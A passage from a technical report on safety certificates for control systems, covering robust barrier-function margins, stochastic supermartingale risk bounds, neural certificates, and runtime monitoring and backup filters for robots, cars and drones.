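A robot that can reverse does better. Suppose the robot should stay at least 1 m from a wall and directly controls its speed towards the wall. If d is its distance from the wall in metres and B = 1 − d, the filter limits that speed to γ(d − 1). Wheel slip adds up to 0.1 m/s. With γ = 1, the filter still guarantees B ≤ 0.1, so the robot stays at least 90 cm from the wall. With γ = 0.05, it guarantees only B ≤ 2, which includes positions inside the wall, and a steady slip of 0.1 m/s would drive the robot into it. A larger γ keeps the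 enlarged set small, but the robot approaches faster and brakes later and harder.

A designer who doesn't know δ in advance can still add a margin. Suppose the disturbance adds to the input, and let s be how fast B rises per unit of disturbance. For any k > 0,

sδ ≤ s²/k + kδ²/4,

because the difference between the two sides is a square. A filter that includes s²/k as its margin leaves at most kδ²/4 uncovered, so the set B ≤ kδ²/(4γ) is invariant. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses a construction of this kind. For the slow robot with γ = 0.05, s is 1, so k = 10 lowers the speed limit by 0.1 m/s. With slip of 0.1 m/s, the guaranteed set shrinks from B ≤ 2 to B ≤ 0.5. If the slip doubles, the bound returns to 2.

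Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, tested this approach on a heavy truck following another vehicle. Their model left out the braking system's complicated behaviour. The plain barrier filter was safe in simulation, but on the real truck it allowed a collision when the vehicle ahead braked hard. Alan and colleagues then used the test data to estimate how large the disturbance was and added a margin. The new controller braked earlier and harder, and the truck kept a safe distance.

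### Wrong parameters and outside forces

The best way to handle a model error depends on its source. If only a few constants are uncertain, such as mass or friction, the error can take only certain forms, and a margin for arbitrary errors of the same size would be larger than necessary. *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (Dawson, Qin and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that many dynamics are linear in such constants, or in 1/m when the mass m is unknown. The rate of change of B is then linear in them too, so over a range of values it is greatest at one of the extremes. An input that satisfies the certificate's condition at every extreme therefore satisfies it for every value in between, so the safety filter needs only one constraint per extreme.

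To cover uncertain parameters, one certificate and one input must work for every parameter value. The thrust that holds a 1.5 kg drone in place accelerates a 1 kg drone upwards at half the acceleration of gravity, so no single thrust keeps both still. Dawson and colleagues observed this effect as a small lasting error near the goal, so they guarantee only that the system comes within some tolerance of the goal.

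Wind can change at every moment, so it has no fixed value to identify. The proof therefore has to assume the worst wind at every state, within a strength limit that the designer supplies. If the disturbances have no firm limit and the designer knows only their probabilities, the system needs a different kind of certificate.

### Measurement error, delay and missing variables

A controller can also act on wrong information about the state. A filter then has to choose an input that is safe in every state consistent with the sensor readings. Suppose a car can brake at 5 m/s² and its sensors measure distance to within 1 m and speed to within 0.5 m/s. When the speedometer reads 20 m/s, the car could be moving at 20.5 m/s and need about 42 m to stop. It could also be 1 m closer to the wall than the distance sensor indicates. The filter must start full braking when the sensor reads about 43 m, instead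 of the 40 m that would be enough if the readings were exact.

For a fixed controller, measurement error can be treated as model error. The resulting model error e is at most KMη, where η is the largest possible error in the readings, M is the most the control input can change per unit of reading error, and K is the most the dynamics can change per unit of input. Controllers that react sharply to small changes in the readings have a large M and need a large margin. Liu and colleagues avoid this issue by assuming that the controller measures the state exactly.

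Delay causes a different problem because the model error is briefly as large as the input. If the brakes respond 0.3 seconds after the command, the model has the car slowing at 5 m/s² during that time while the real car coasts. At 20 m/s, B rises by 6 m before the brakes act. It is better to handle the delay by adding to the state the commands that the controller has sent but the machine has not yet carried out, because treating the delay as a permanent error of 5 m/s² would mean assuming a car with no brakes. If the car coasts until the brakes act, the barrier function becomes v²/10 + 0.3v − d, and the car needs 46 m to stop from 20 m/s.

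A variable that the model omits can be harder to deal with. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) gives the example of a child who steps out from behind a large bus. The safe action depends on whether the child is there, but a function of the car's position and speed alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so it has to treat both as dangerous or risk a collision. If a child might appear 10 m ahead, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² with no delay must pass the bus at no more than 10 m/s. This worst-case rule works if the hidden variable's effect has a known limit.

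Collecting more data may not reveal the effect. Suppose a child is behind the bus on one pass in a hundred, and human drivers can see the child and always brake. In the recorded data, cars that keep their speed never hit anyone, because the drivers kept their speed only when the road was clear. A controller that cannot see the child would learn from this data that keeping speed is safe, and would hit the child. A longer recording of the same drivers would contain the same bias. Jing and Nakahira use methods from causal inference to correct for such biases under additional assumptions, and they limit the probability of failure over an episode of fixed length instead of proving that a set of states is invariant.

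### Neural certificates trained with a margin

Dawson and colleagues (2021) used a training loss that penalises violations at every extreme of the parameter range, then simulated the resulting controllers with randomly chosen parameters. They found no safety violations for a quadrotor whose mass ranged from 1.0 to 1.5, or for a second drone that hovered close to the ground and whose mass ranged from 1.47 to 2.0. A planar quadrotor flying between obstacles, with mass and rotational inertia up to 5 per cent above nominal, reached its goal without a collision in 83 per cent of trials.

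Dawson and colleagues compared their neural certificates with robust model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a few steps ahead against worst-case errors. Its best success rate on the planar quadrotor was 53 per cent. On a Segway that had to duck under an obstacle, it was safe in at most 21 per cent of trials, compared with 100 per cent for the neural certificate. These results don't isolate the benefit of the margin, because the comparison method used linearised dynamics and they did not test a certificate trained without a margin. They also did not verify their certificates at every state, and plots on fine grids show small violations.

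Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, make the missing comparison and verify the results. Their certificate V is at most 1 at every initial state, above 1 at every unsafe state, and falls by at least ε per step until the system reaches its goal. If the next state can be off by δ, V still falls by at least ε − Lδ, so the proof holds for any δ below ε/L. They train for robustness in three ways:

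- A penalty on the network's weights keeps L below a chosen limit.
- The loss requires V to fall by an additional Lδ at each sampled state.
- A gradient search finds the error within δ that makes the next value of V largest, and training requires a sufficient decrease even there.

After training, a verifier finds the largest δ for which it can prove the conditions at every relevant state. This proves robustness to much larger errors than the Lipschitz formula alone. For the pendulum, ε was 0.005 and the limit on L was 3. An error of δ in both state variables has length √2δ, so the formula covers δ only up to about 0.0012. In the main experiment, the verifier proved robustness up to 0.0084 because it uses the actual shape of V instead of the steepest slope the weights might allow.

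The same experiment gave only 0.0015 for a pendulum certificate trained without a margin, but that run was unusually poor. Over five runs, the proven bound averaged 0.0042 without a margin, 0.0072 with the limit on L and 0.0081 with the gradient search. For a docking spacecraft with four state variables, limiting L raised the average from 0.0086 to 0.0163. A realistic estimate of the improvement is a factor of about two, rather than the 4.6 in the paper's abstract.

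Wang and colleagues also simulated the controllers from 10,000 starting states while an adversary chose the error at every step to maximize V. A run failed if the system entered the unsafe set or did not reach the goal within 200 steps. The table shows failure rates averaged over two trained models.

| System | Largest error per state variable | No margin | Limit on L | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
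| Pendulum | 0.005 | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Pendulum | 0.008 | 59% | 0% | 0% |
| Pendulum | 0.01 | 61% | 30% | 11% |
| Docking | 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Docking | 0.03 | 59% | 0% | 49% |
| Docking | 0.05 | 66% | 17% | 83% |

The gradient search worked well for errors of the size used in training (0.005 for the pendulum and 0.01 for docking). At 0.05 on the docking task, it did worse than training without a margin. With random errors of up to 0.05, none of the controllers failed on either task, even those that failed from most starting states under much smaller adversarial errors. Random tests can therefore make a controller look robust when a persistent error in one direction, such as weak brakes, would make it fail.

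### What a margin costs

A margin usually reduces the certified set. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, point out that a margin based on an upper limit for the error term often excludes states from which the system could in fact stay safe. They start instead from the largest set that any controller can keep safe against every permitted disturbance. Let ℓ(x) be a function that is positive exactly on the unsafe states, such as −d for the car. In the present sign convention, the barrier function for the largest set satisfies

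B(x) = max{ℓ(x), min over inputs of max over disturbances of B(next state)}.

B(x) is the highest value that ℓ will ever reach under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. For a car whose full braking can be anywhere between 4 and 5 m/s², B(x) = v²/8 − d. At 20 m/s, the car therefore needs 50 m, which is 10 m more than if its full braking were known to be 5 m/s². No valid certificate for that range can require less than 50 m.

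Solving this equation on a grid becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows, so Oh and colleagues approximate B with reinforcement learning against an adversary that learns to choose harmful disturbances. The method needs a simulator but no equations for the dynamics. On a disturbed pendulum, the learned set nearly matched the largest one. On a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables, all 50 trials with the method were safe. Only 38 per cent were safe with a filter that switches to a fallback controller when the proposed input would leave the safe set, and 16 per cent without a filter. The theorem applies to the exact B, but a trained network only approximates it. Even with 50 safe trials out of 50, the true failure rate could be almost 6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

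Sometimes no certificate exists. If wheel slip can push the robot towards the wall at 0.2 m/s and the robot can reverse at only 0.1 m/s, no starting distance is safe forever. A failed search for a certificate suggests that none exists but does not prove it. When Wang and colleagues lowered the limit on L from 1 to 0.8 for the docking spacecraft, training did not converge within 12 hours, but a different network or a longer run might have succeeded.

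The added margin let the truck stop safely instead of colliding. But a designer who doubles every error bound to be careful can end up with a car that won't move or a certified set that excludes the states where the system has to work. The bound should therefore be as tight as the evidence supports. Measuring the error on the real machine, as Alan and colleagues did, can justify a smaller bound than guesswork would.

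### Error bounds that must hold forever

A robust certificate assumes that the model's error never exceeds a stated bound, rather than that the model is exact. The induction uses this assumption at every step, so a guarantee without a time limit needs the bound to hold without a time limit too. Suppose the car's brakes can decelerate it at 5 m/s² when new and lose 0.1 m/s² a year. A certificate that assumes at least 4 m/s² is valid only for the first ten years, although the brakes change too little on any one day for the driver to notice.

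If one certificate covers the whole permitted range of a parameter, the guarantee holds even when the parameter changes within that range. For example, the barrier v²/8 − d stays valid if the braking limit moves between 4 and 5 m/s² during a single stop. Separate certificates for each constant value do not give this protection. A car doing 20 m/s at 40 m from the wall is inside the certified set for 5 m/s². If its brakes overheat at that moment and the braking limit drops to 4 m/s², the car is outside the set for 4 m/s² and can no longer avoid the wall. Liu and colleagues assume that the true parameter stays constant while their controller narrows down its value during operation.

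Oh and colleagues treat the permitted disturbances as part of the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is supposed to work. Tests can show that the error stayed within the bound under past conditions, but not that it always will. For the car, a mechanic can keep the certificate valid by replacing the brake pads before wear reduces the braking deceleration to 4 m/s², so the guarantee depends on the maintenance schedule as well as the barrier function.

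## Random disturbances and the return of a time limit

If random noise has a fixed maximum size, the worst-case methods for model error also cover noise, and the guarantee still has no time limit. But the certified set then has to allow for the worst possible noise at every step, indefinitely. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, simulated an example in which B shrinks by 1 per cent at each step and then changes by a random amount between −1 and 1. If B starts at or below 100, it never exceeds 100, because 0.99 × 100 + 1 = 100. No smaller limit holds with certainty. Yet with uniformly distributed noise, B typically strays only about 4 from zero, and a system that starts at zero would take 69 steps to reach 50 even if the noise added 1 every time.

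Gaussian noise, the usual bell-curve model, has no maximum. Very large disturbances are extremely rare, but over unlimited time even extremely rare events happen.

### A small risk at every step

In another example from Cosner and colleagues, the state must stay between −1 and 1. At each step the controller can move it to any point, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 then shifts it. The controller's best choice is to aim for 0, but each step still has a 32 per cent chance of ending outside the range. The chance of staying inside for ten steps is 0.68¹⁰, or about 2 per cent.

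If the chance of leaving the safe set in the next step is at least some p > 0 from every safe state, the chance of staying inside for K steps is at most (1 − p)^K. This bound falls to zero as K grows, so the system eventually leaves with probability one.

Suppose a controller takes 100 steps a second and each step carries a one-in-a-million risk of failure. An hour has 360,000 steps, so the chance of surviving it is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^360,000, or about 70 per cent. For a day, with 8.64 million steps, it is about 0.02 per cent. For the system to survive a year with 99 per cent probability, the risk per step would have to be about three in a trillion.

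Even when failure is certain eventually, it can be too far off to matter. Suppose a robot aims at the same point near a wall at every step and misses by a Gaussian error. If the point is five standard deviations from the wall, the robot hits the wall after about ten hours on average. At ten standard deviations, the average is about 40 trillion years. But that figure assumes the noise stays Gaussian for errors far too rare to measure in any test, and a gust or a sensor fault would probably cause a collision first.

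The argument also requires the risk per step to have a fixed positive minimum. If the risk is 1 per cent in the first step and falls tenfold with each further step, the total never reaches 1.2 per cent.

### Supermartingale certificates

For a random system, a certificate can bound the probability of ever becoming unsafe. Let S be a function of the state with these properties:

1. S(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
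2. S(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state.
3. At every safe state x, the expected value of S at the next step is at most S(x).

The third condition makes S a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. The chance that the system ever becomes unsafe is then at most S(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state.

The proof uses many runs from x₀, each frozen when it becomes unsafe. The average of S over all runs never rises, so after k steps it is still at most S(x₀). S is at least 1 on every frozen run and never negative on the others, so the share of frozen runs is at most S(x₀). This bound does not depend on k, so it holds for all time.

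Jean Ville published the general inequality in 1939. It implies that a gambler who starts with $1, plays only fair games and cannot borrow has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching $100. The probability in a certificate's guarantee comes from the noise in the system, unlike the confidence level of a sampling test.

The smallest S that meets all three conditions is the true probability of ever becoming unsafe from each state. A certificate with S(x₀) < 1 therefore exists exactly when that probability is below 1 at x₀. A system with Gaussian noise of constant strength is certain to leave a bounded safe set eventually, so it has no such certificate. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) cites a result by Harold Kushner that no supermartingale exists on a bounded set where the noise does not vanish.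 The constant S = 1 is an exception, but it only shows that the probability of becoming unsafe is at most 1.

With bounded noise, there may be a set that no permitted disturbance can push the system out of. Setting S = 0 on that set and S = 1 elsewhere then gives a failure probability of zero, so the worst-case guarantee is a special case of the probabilistic one.

A useful S can also exist if the noise fades as the system approaches its target. Suppose each step multiplies a deviation x by either 1.5 or 0.4, with equal probability, and the system is unsafe once |x| reaches 10. The average factor is 0.95, so S = |x|/10 is a supermartingale. Starting from x = 1, the chance of ever becoming unsafe is at most 10 per cent.

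In the remaining case, the system moves away from danger. Suppose a robot backs away from a wall by 1 m per step on average, with a Gaussian error of standard deviation 1 m. If d is its distance from the wall in metres, S = e^{−2d} is a supermartingale, because the retreat multiplies S by e^{−2} and the noise multiplies its average by e², so its average stays the same. From 5 m away, the chance of ever hitting the wall is at most e^{−10}, or about 0.005 per cent. The robot is a counterexample to the claim by Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, that unbounded noise makes entering any unsafe region certain over unlimited time.

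*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) lists related results for other goals. For example, if S falls on average by at least ε per step outside a target set, the expected time to reach the target is at most S(x₀)/ε.

### Letting the certificate rise

Where no useful supermartingale exists, a weaker condition can still limit the risk over a fixed time. Suppose the expected value of S may rise by up to c per step. After T steps, the average over the runs is at most S(x₀) + cT, so the same argument gives

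chance of becoming unsafe within T steps ≤ S(x₀) + cT.

With S(x₀) = 0.01 and c = 0.00001, the bound is 2 per cent for 1,000 steps, 11 per cent for 10,000 and 100 per cent for 99,000, at which point it guarantees nothing. For a controller that takes 100 steps a second, these times are 10 seconds, 100 seconds and 16.5 minutes. The system may well remain safe for much longer, but this certificate cannot be used to prove it.

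Santoyo and colleagues obtain a better bound by using a limit that depends on the state. In continuous time, they require S to rise at an expected rate of at most −αS + β. If β is no greater than α, then

chance of becoming unsafe within time T ≤ 1 − (1 − S(x₀))e^{−βT}.

With S(x₀) = 0.01, β = 0.00001 and T = 99,000, this formula gives 63 per cent instead of 100. It has the same form as the survival calculation, with β as the risk per unit of time, so the guarantee still weakens as T increases.

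Sometimes S rises on average over one step but not over two. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, show that this is enough to bound the risk without a time limit. On the even-numbered steps, S is a supermartingale that starts at S(x₀). On the odd-numbered steps, it is a supermartingale whose starting value is at most S(x₀) + c on average. The risks of becoming unsafe on even and odd steps therefore add up to at most 2S(x₀) + c, which is 2.001 per cent for the numbers above. The bound is useful only if the system has a chance of staying safe forever.

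### A false guarantee of certainty

*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020; final version 2021) stated a theorem that seemed to avoid all these limits. It extended the usual barrier condition to continuous-time systems with Gaussian noise by replacing the rate of change of B with its expected rate. In this report's sign convention, the expected rate must be at most −B wherever B < 0. According to the theorem, a system that meets this condition and starts in the certified set stays there for all time with probability one.

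*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted it with a one-line example, Brownian motion, in which a point x moves at random and its displacement after t seconds is Gaussian with mean zero and variance t. The safe set is x ≥ 0, so h(x) = x and B = −x. The expected rate of change of B is zero, and −B = x is positive inside the set, so the condition holds.

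But the point does not stay in the set. Starting from x = 1, it has a 32 per cent chance of reaching zero within one second and a 92 per cent chance within 100 seconds, and it eventually crosses zero with probability one. The condition limits only the average of B, which can be −1 even when B is −11 in half the runs and +9 in the other half.

The error was in an induction over time. The proof fixed a level θ > 0 and split the timeline wherever h crossed it. It then compared h with a simpler random process on each piece in turn, using the result for one piece to start the next. This argument covers all time only if the pieces together cover all time. But once Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often within any length of time, however short. The crossing times in the proof therefore all coincide, and the induction goes through infinitely many pieces without getting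 past the first crossing.

According to *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions for Economics* (2023), many applications had used the condition by then, and it had more than 50 citations. Results that used the condition only to bound risk over a finite time do not depend on the false theorem.

Clark's paper also contained a second kind of barrier function, which goes to infinity at the edge of the safe set. So and colleagues could not repair the original proof for it, but they found a different one and used it to derive a corrected condition. Let m = −B be the remaining margin, and let σ be the strength of the noise in m. Wherever m > 0, the expected rate of change of m must be at least

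σ²/m − m²α(m),

where α is any increasing function with α(0) = 0. A system that starts strictly inside the safe set then stays there with probability one.

The new term, σ²/m, grows without limit near the edge. If the noise alone would spread a robot's position by about 1 m in one second, the controller must push it away from the edge at about 1 m/s when the margin is 1 m and at 100 m/s when it is 1 cm. No real motor can do this, so the condition is realistic only if the noise fades near the edge, for instance if σ is proportional to m.

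An unlimited push must also grow fast enough. With constant noise, So and colleagues show that a push proportional to 1/√m still leaves a positive chance of reaching the edge. A push of kσ²/m prevents this if k is at least 1/2, so the corrected condition requires about twice the necessary push in this case. Neither rule works for a digital controller with constant Gaussian noise, because the controller acts only at intervals and the noise can carry the state across the edge in between.

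### Tighter bounds for a fixed number of steps

Bounds based on Ville's inequality can be very loose. Suppose a robot starts 5 m from a wall in a room where it can never be more than 10 m away, and its expected distance from the wall never falls from one step to the next. With S = 1 − d/10, where d is the distance in metres, the chance of ever hitting the wall is at most 50 per cent. The bound is the same whether the noise moves the robot by metres or by millimetres, because it accounts only for the average movement.

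Cosner and colleagues replace Ville's inequality with one that David Freedman proved in the 1970s. It also uses the variance of the noise. Let the margin m start at m₀, with an expected value that never falls. If the margin never lands more than δ below its expected value in one step and its standard deviation per step is at most σ, then the chance of becoming unsafe within K steps is at most

(v/(λ + v))^{λ + v} e^λ, with λ = m₀/δ and v = Kσ²/δ².

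This needs no upper limit on the margin, so it works for a robot in an open field. But it does not cover Gaussian noise, because there is then no largest drop δ.

Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds*, cover Gaussian noise by letting the designer apply a curved function to the margin before using Ville's inequality. For the robot, one can choose

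exp(−am + (K − k)a²σ²/2)

at step k. Its expected value never rises, and the best choice of a gives a bound of exp(−m₀²/(2Kσ²)). The table compares the three bounds for 100 steps from 5 m. Freedman's bound assumes that δ is 1 m, and the last column assumes Gaussian noise and no limit on the distance.

| Standard deviation per step | Ville, S = 1 − d/10 | Freedman | Exponential function |
|---|---|---|---|
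| 0.1 m | 50% | 0.3% | 0.0004% |
| 0.2 m | 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 0.5 m | 50% | 63% | 61% |

The newer bounds are far better when the noise is small, but worse when it is large. Cosner and colleagues prove that Freedman's bound is at least as good as Ville's if Kσ² ≤ m₀δ and the starting margin is far enough below its maximum. Both tighter bounds approach 100 per cent as K grows.

Cosner and colleagues also applied their bound to a simulated two-legged robot walking around a circular obstacle. The margin was the distance to the obstacle, which has no maximum, so the standard Ville bound did not apply.

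### Neural certificates for random systems

Mathiesen and colleagues trained S as a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. Their loss includes the bound S(x₀) + cT, so training reduces the certified risk as well as violations of the conditions. They then check the conditions using bound propagation.

Bounding the expected next value of S takes an extra step because it is an average over all possible disturbances. Mathiesen and colleagues divide the disturbances into cells and find a linear upper bound on the next value of S in each cell. The average of a linear function over a cell depends only on the cell's probability and the mean disturbance within it, and both have exact formulas for common noise distributions. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) instead uses a grid and Lipschitz constants.

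The table compares the certified probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps with the best result from sum-of-squares polynomials of degree up to 15.

| System | State variables | Neural certificate | Best polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 99.997% | 99.976% |
| Polynomial | 2 | 99.2% | 68.1% |
| Dubins car (a simple steering model) | 3 | 87.0% | 0% |

The neural certificate helped most on the two nonlinear systems. For the linear one, the polynomial method gave nearly the same answer in minutes instead of hours. The 87 per cent figure for the car still allows a failure risk of up to 13 per cent, which would be unacceptable on a road.

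Mathiesen and colleagues also set S to zero outside the modelled region, although Gaussian noise can push the state there. The bound behind these figures therefore covers entering the unsafe part of the region, but not leaving the region in a single jump.

Zhi and colleagues certified four systems with neural controllers, including a pendulum and a cart balancing a pole, under bounded random errors in the measured state. Their tool first looks for a certificate of safety with probability one. If it finds none, it looks for a probability bound without a time limit, and if that bound is too weak, it looks for one with a time limit. For the cart with errors of up to 0.01, the tool found no ordinary certificate, but a version that looks two steps ahead proved safety for all time. With errors of up to 0.03, the cart became unsafe in 207 simulated runs, so no such proof can exist.

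The tool also computes upper limits on the probability of staying safe, which show how loose the lower limits could be. In the tests, the simulated probabilities fell between the two. However, Zhi and colleagues report averages over 10,000 starting states, and an average can be high even if a few of those states are dangerous.

One of their finite-time formulas can give a wrong bound as printed. When the expected next value of S is at most half the present value, the formula limits the risk of becoming unsafe within T steps to S(x₀)/2^T. Consider a system that becomes unsafe in the first step with probability 25 per cent and otherwise stays safe forever. The conditions hold if S is 0.5 at the start, 1 if the system is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The formula then puts the risk within ten steps below 0.05 per cent, although it is 25 per cent. The error arises because S does not keep halving in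 runs that have already become unsafe. Ville's inequality gives a valid bound of 50 per cent.

*Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Su, De Sterck and Liu, 2025) gives probability bounds without a time limit for systems whose noise vanishes at the target. If the expected rate of change of a Lyapunov function V is negative wherever V < c, except at the target, then a system starting at x₀ in that set stays there and converges to the target with probability at least 1 − V(x₀)/c.

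Their example is an oscillator with two state variables and noise proportional to each variable. The solver dReal verified the quadratic function

V = 2.2439x₁² − 1.561x₁x₂ + 1.4634x₂²

up to c = 2.3151. From (0.2, 0.2), the bound gives at least a 96 per cent chance of convergence, and from (0.5, 0.5) at least 77 per cent. A neural function W with three hidden layers of ten neurons covers a larger region but fails its conditions near the target. Su and colleagues therefore use W to bound the chance of reaching a small set around the target, and V to bound the chance of converging from there. The product of the two is a lower bound for the whole journey.

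Noise can even help a system converge. Su and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs of an oscillator with noise, starting from a point outside the noise-free oscillator's region of attraction, and more than 10 per cent converged.

All these probabilities depend on the assumed noise. Freedman's bound requires only upper limits on the variance and the largest drop, so it still holds if the noise distribution changes within those limits. A supermartingale certificate can become invalid if the average effect of the noise shifts even slightly, and *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) presents a method for detecting this while the system runs.

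## Monitoring, adapting and repairing a certificate in operation

A proof made before deployment depends on assumptions about the model, the noise and the unsafe set. Once the system runs, its trajectory provides evidence about those assumptions. Software can use this evidence to raise an alarm or correct the model, and it can rebuild part of the certificate if the unsafe set changes.

### Checking only the states ahead

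A full check covers every state, although a single trajectory visits very few of them. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, therefore check a ReLU barrier function only where the system could go next. At each step, their monitor does the following:

1. It computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a horizon h, given the limits on the control input.
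2. If the region contains no unsafe state, the monitor takes no action.
3. Otherwise it finds the pieces of the surface B = 0 that lie in the region and checks the barrier condition on each.
4. If a piece fails, it sounds an alarm, which can trigger a fallback controller.

The monitor needs a model of the system but no access to the controller's network. Henzinger and colleagues tested it on a satellite with six state variables. One of the barrier networks had eight layers of 16 neurons, and the offline verifier SEEV had neither proved nor refuted its validity in two hours. For this network, the monitor found violations on 5 of 323 simulated trajectories when it checked 4 seconds ahead, and on 164 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. It took less than 16 milliseconds on average per 0.1-second control step. It raised no alarm on two smaller networks that SEEV had proved valid.

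An alarm means that the certificate fails somewhere the system might go, not necessarily that the system will collide. The absence of an alarm guarantees safety only for the next h units of time. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) describes monitors that check for both certificate violations and unsafe states, and uses the results to repair the controller and the certificate. Such a monitor can detect only problems that occur on the finite trajectories it observes. For example, the car whose brake releases between 9.99 and 10 m/s could drive for years at lower speeds without the fault appearing.

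### An alarm needs a way out

Suppose a monitor sounds an alarm when the car would reach the wall within one second at its present speed. At 20 m/s the alarm sounds 20 m from the wall, only half the distance the car needs to stop. Henzinger and colleagues suggest the time a vehicle needs to stop as a possible horizon. They acknowledge that a fallback may still react too late if the system is already close to leaving the certified set.

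A more reliable design checks the fallback before each step. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several filters that do this. One of them, model predictive shielding, simulates one more step of the controller followed by the fallback manoeuvre. It lets the controller act only if this whole trajectory avoids the unsafe set and ends in a set that the fallback keeps invariant.

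For the car, the fallback is full braking, and the invariant set contains every state in which the car is parked in front of the wall. Suppose the filter checks ten times a second while the car coasts at 20 m/s, a speed from which it needs 40 m to stop. At 43 m from the wall, the filter allows another step of coasting because that would leave 41 m. At 41 m, another step would leave only 39 m, so the filter brakes and the car stops 1 m from the wall.

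This gives a guarantee without a time limit, because each approval comes with a complete plan that ends in a safe place. If the next check fails, the system carries out the rest of the last approved plan. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) proves that such a plan is safe for all future time, even though the simulation covers only a finite horizon. Beyond that horizon, the proof relies on the invariance of the final set, which has to be established in advance. This is trivial for a parked car. A drone would need a certified set of hovering states, which is still a much smaller task than certifying every manoeuvre.

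The gatekeeper method also searches for the best moment to switch to the fallback. For example, a car approaching a railway crossing must not stop on the tracks. Close to the tracks, driving on for a tenth of a second and then braking would leave the car on them, so model predictive shielding stops the car before the crossing. Gatekeeper can find a plan that drives on for three seconds and then brakes, stopping the car safely on the other side. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the controller act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more.

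Both methods assume that the model predicts the fallback correctly. If worn brakes slowed the car at only 4 m/s², it would hit the wall under the plan approved at 43 m.

### Alarms for random systems

In a random system, a single step cannot refute a supermartingale certificate S, because S may rise by chance even if its expected value does not. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, accumulate evidence over many steps. Their monitor starts with a score M = 1 and after each step multiplies it by

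1 + λ · (change in S).

It sets λ ≥ 0 before the step, using the recent changes in S. The alarm sounds when M reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5 per cent. If the certificate is valid, M is itself a supermartingale, so by Ville's inequality the chance of a false alarm is at most α, however long the run lasts.

The alarm can come too late. To keep M from going negative, the method caps λ at 1/S(x), so on a path where S rises at every step, M grows by at most the same factor as S. If S starts at 0.1, M is at most 10 when S reaches 1, and by then the system may already be unsafe. Cao and colleagues state that the monitor tests the certificate and does not predict entry into the unsafe set. Lowering the threshold would bring earlier alarms, but they prove that no fixed schedule of thresholds can go below 1/α and still limit false alarms to α in every case. In a test on a robot controlled by a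 vision-language-action model, combining the monitors with a predefined intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs.

The limit on false alarms applies to each run separately, so a hundred runs with a valid certificate could produce five false alarms on average. The operator can keep the total risk of a false alarm below 5 per cent over unlimited runs by halving the allowance with each run, but by the tenth run the threshold would be 20,480 instead of 20, and the monitor would miss much more.

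### Learning the model error

A filter can also use the trajectory to correct its model. It can estimate the error term by comparing the actual and predicted rates of change of B, and add that term to the barrier condition. The car with worn brakes would brake earlier next time, provided the filter detects the wear while the car still has room to stop.

Early work learned such corrections over repeated trials. *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) did this for a Segway, with mass and electrical parameters off by up to 15 per cent in simulation. *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* (2020) related the strength of the guarantee to the error that remains after learning. Choi, Castañeda and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, learned the error terms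 for a two-legged robot crossing stepping stones. Csomay-Shanklin, Cosner and colleagues (2021), in *Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions*, worked on the stepping-stone problem with a physical robot, AMBER-3M. A guarantee also requires a bound on the remaining error, and two papers from October 2026 estimate one during operation.

### A conformal bound on the remaining error

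Pan and colleagues train a neural network in flight to represent the difference between a drone's actual motion and the motion its model predicts. The network is the learned term in a differential equation, known as a neural ODE, and training compares the equation's predicted trajectories with the measured ones. The filter adds a margin for the network's error, which it calculates by conformal prediction. This method collects recent errors and uses, say, the value that 90 per cent of them stay below as a bound on the next one.

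Standard conformal prediction assumes that the order of the data carries no information, which is false for a drone in changing wind. Pan and colleagues therefore give recent errors more weight. This reduces the problem, but the general theorem for weighted data still lowers the guaranteed coverage by an amount that depends on how much the errors drift. In simulations with a coverage target of 60 per cent, the bound held between 57 and 82 per cent of the time.

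The probability applies to one moment at a time. With 100 control steps a second, a 90 per cent target allows ten misses per second on average. Most misses may be harmless, because the error can also push the drone away from danger, but the statement does not bound the chance that a whole flight stays safe. Therefore, the paper's claim to guarantee safety "at all time" is too strong.

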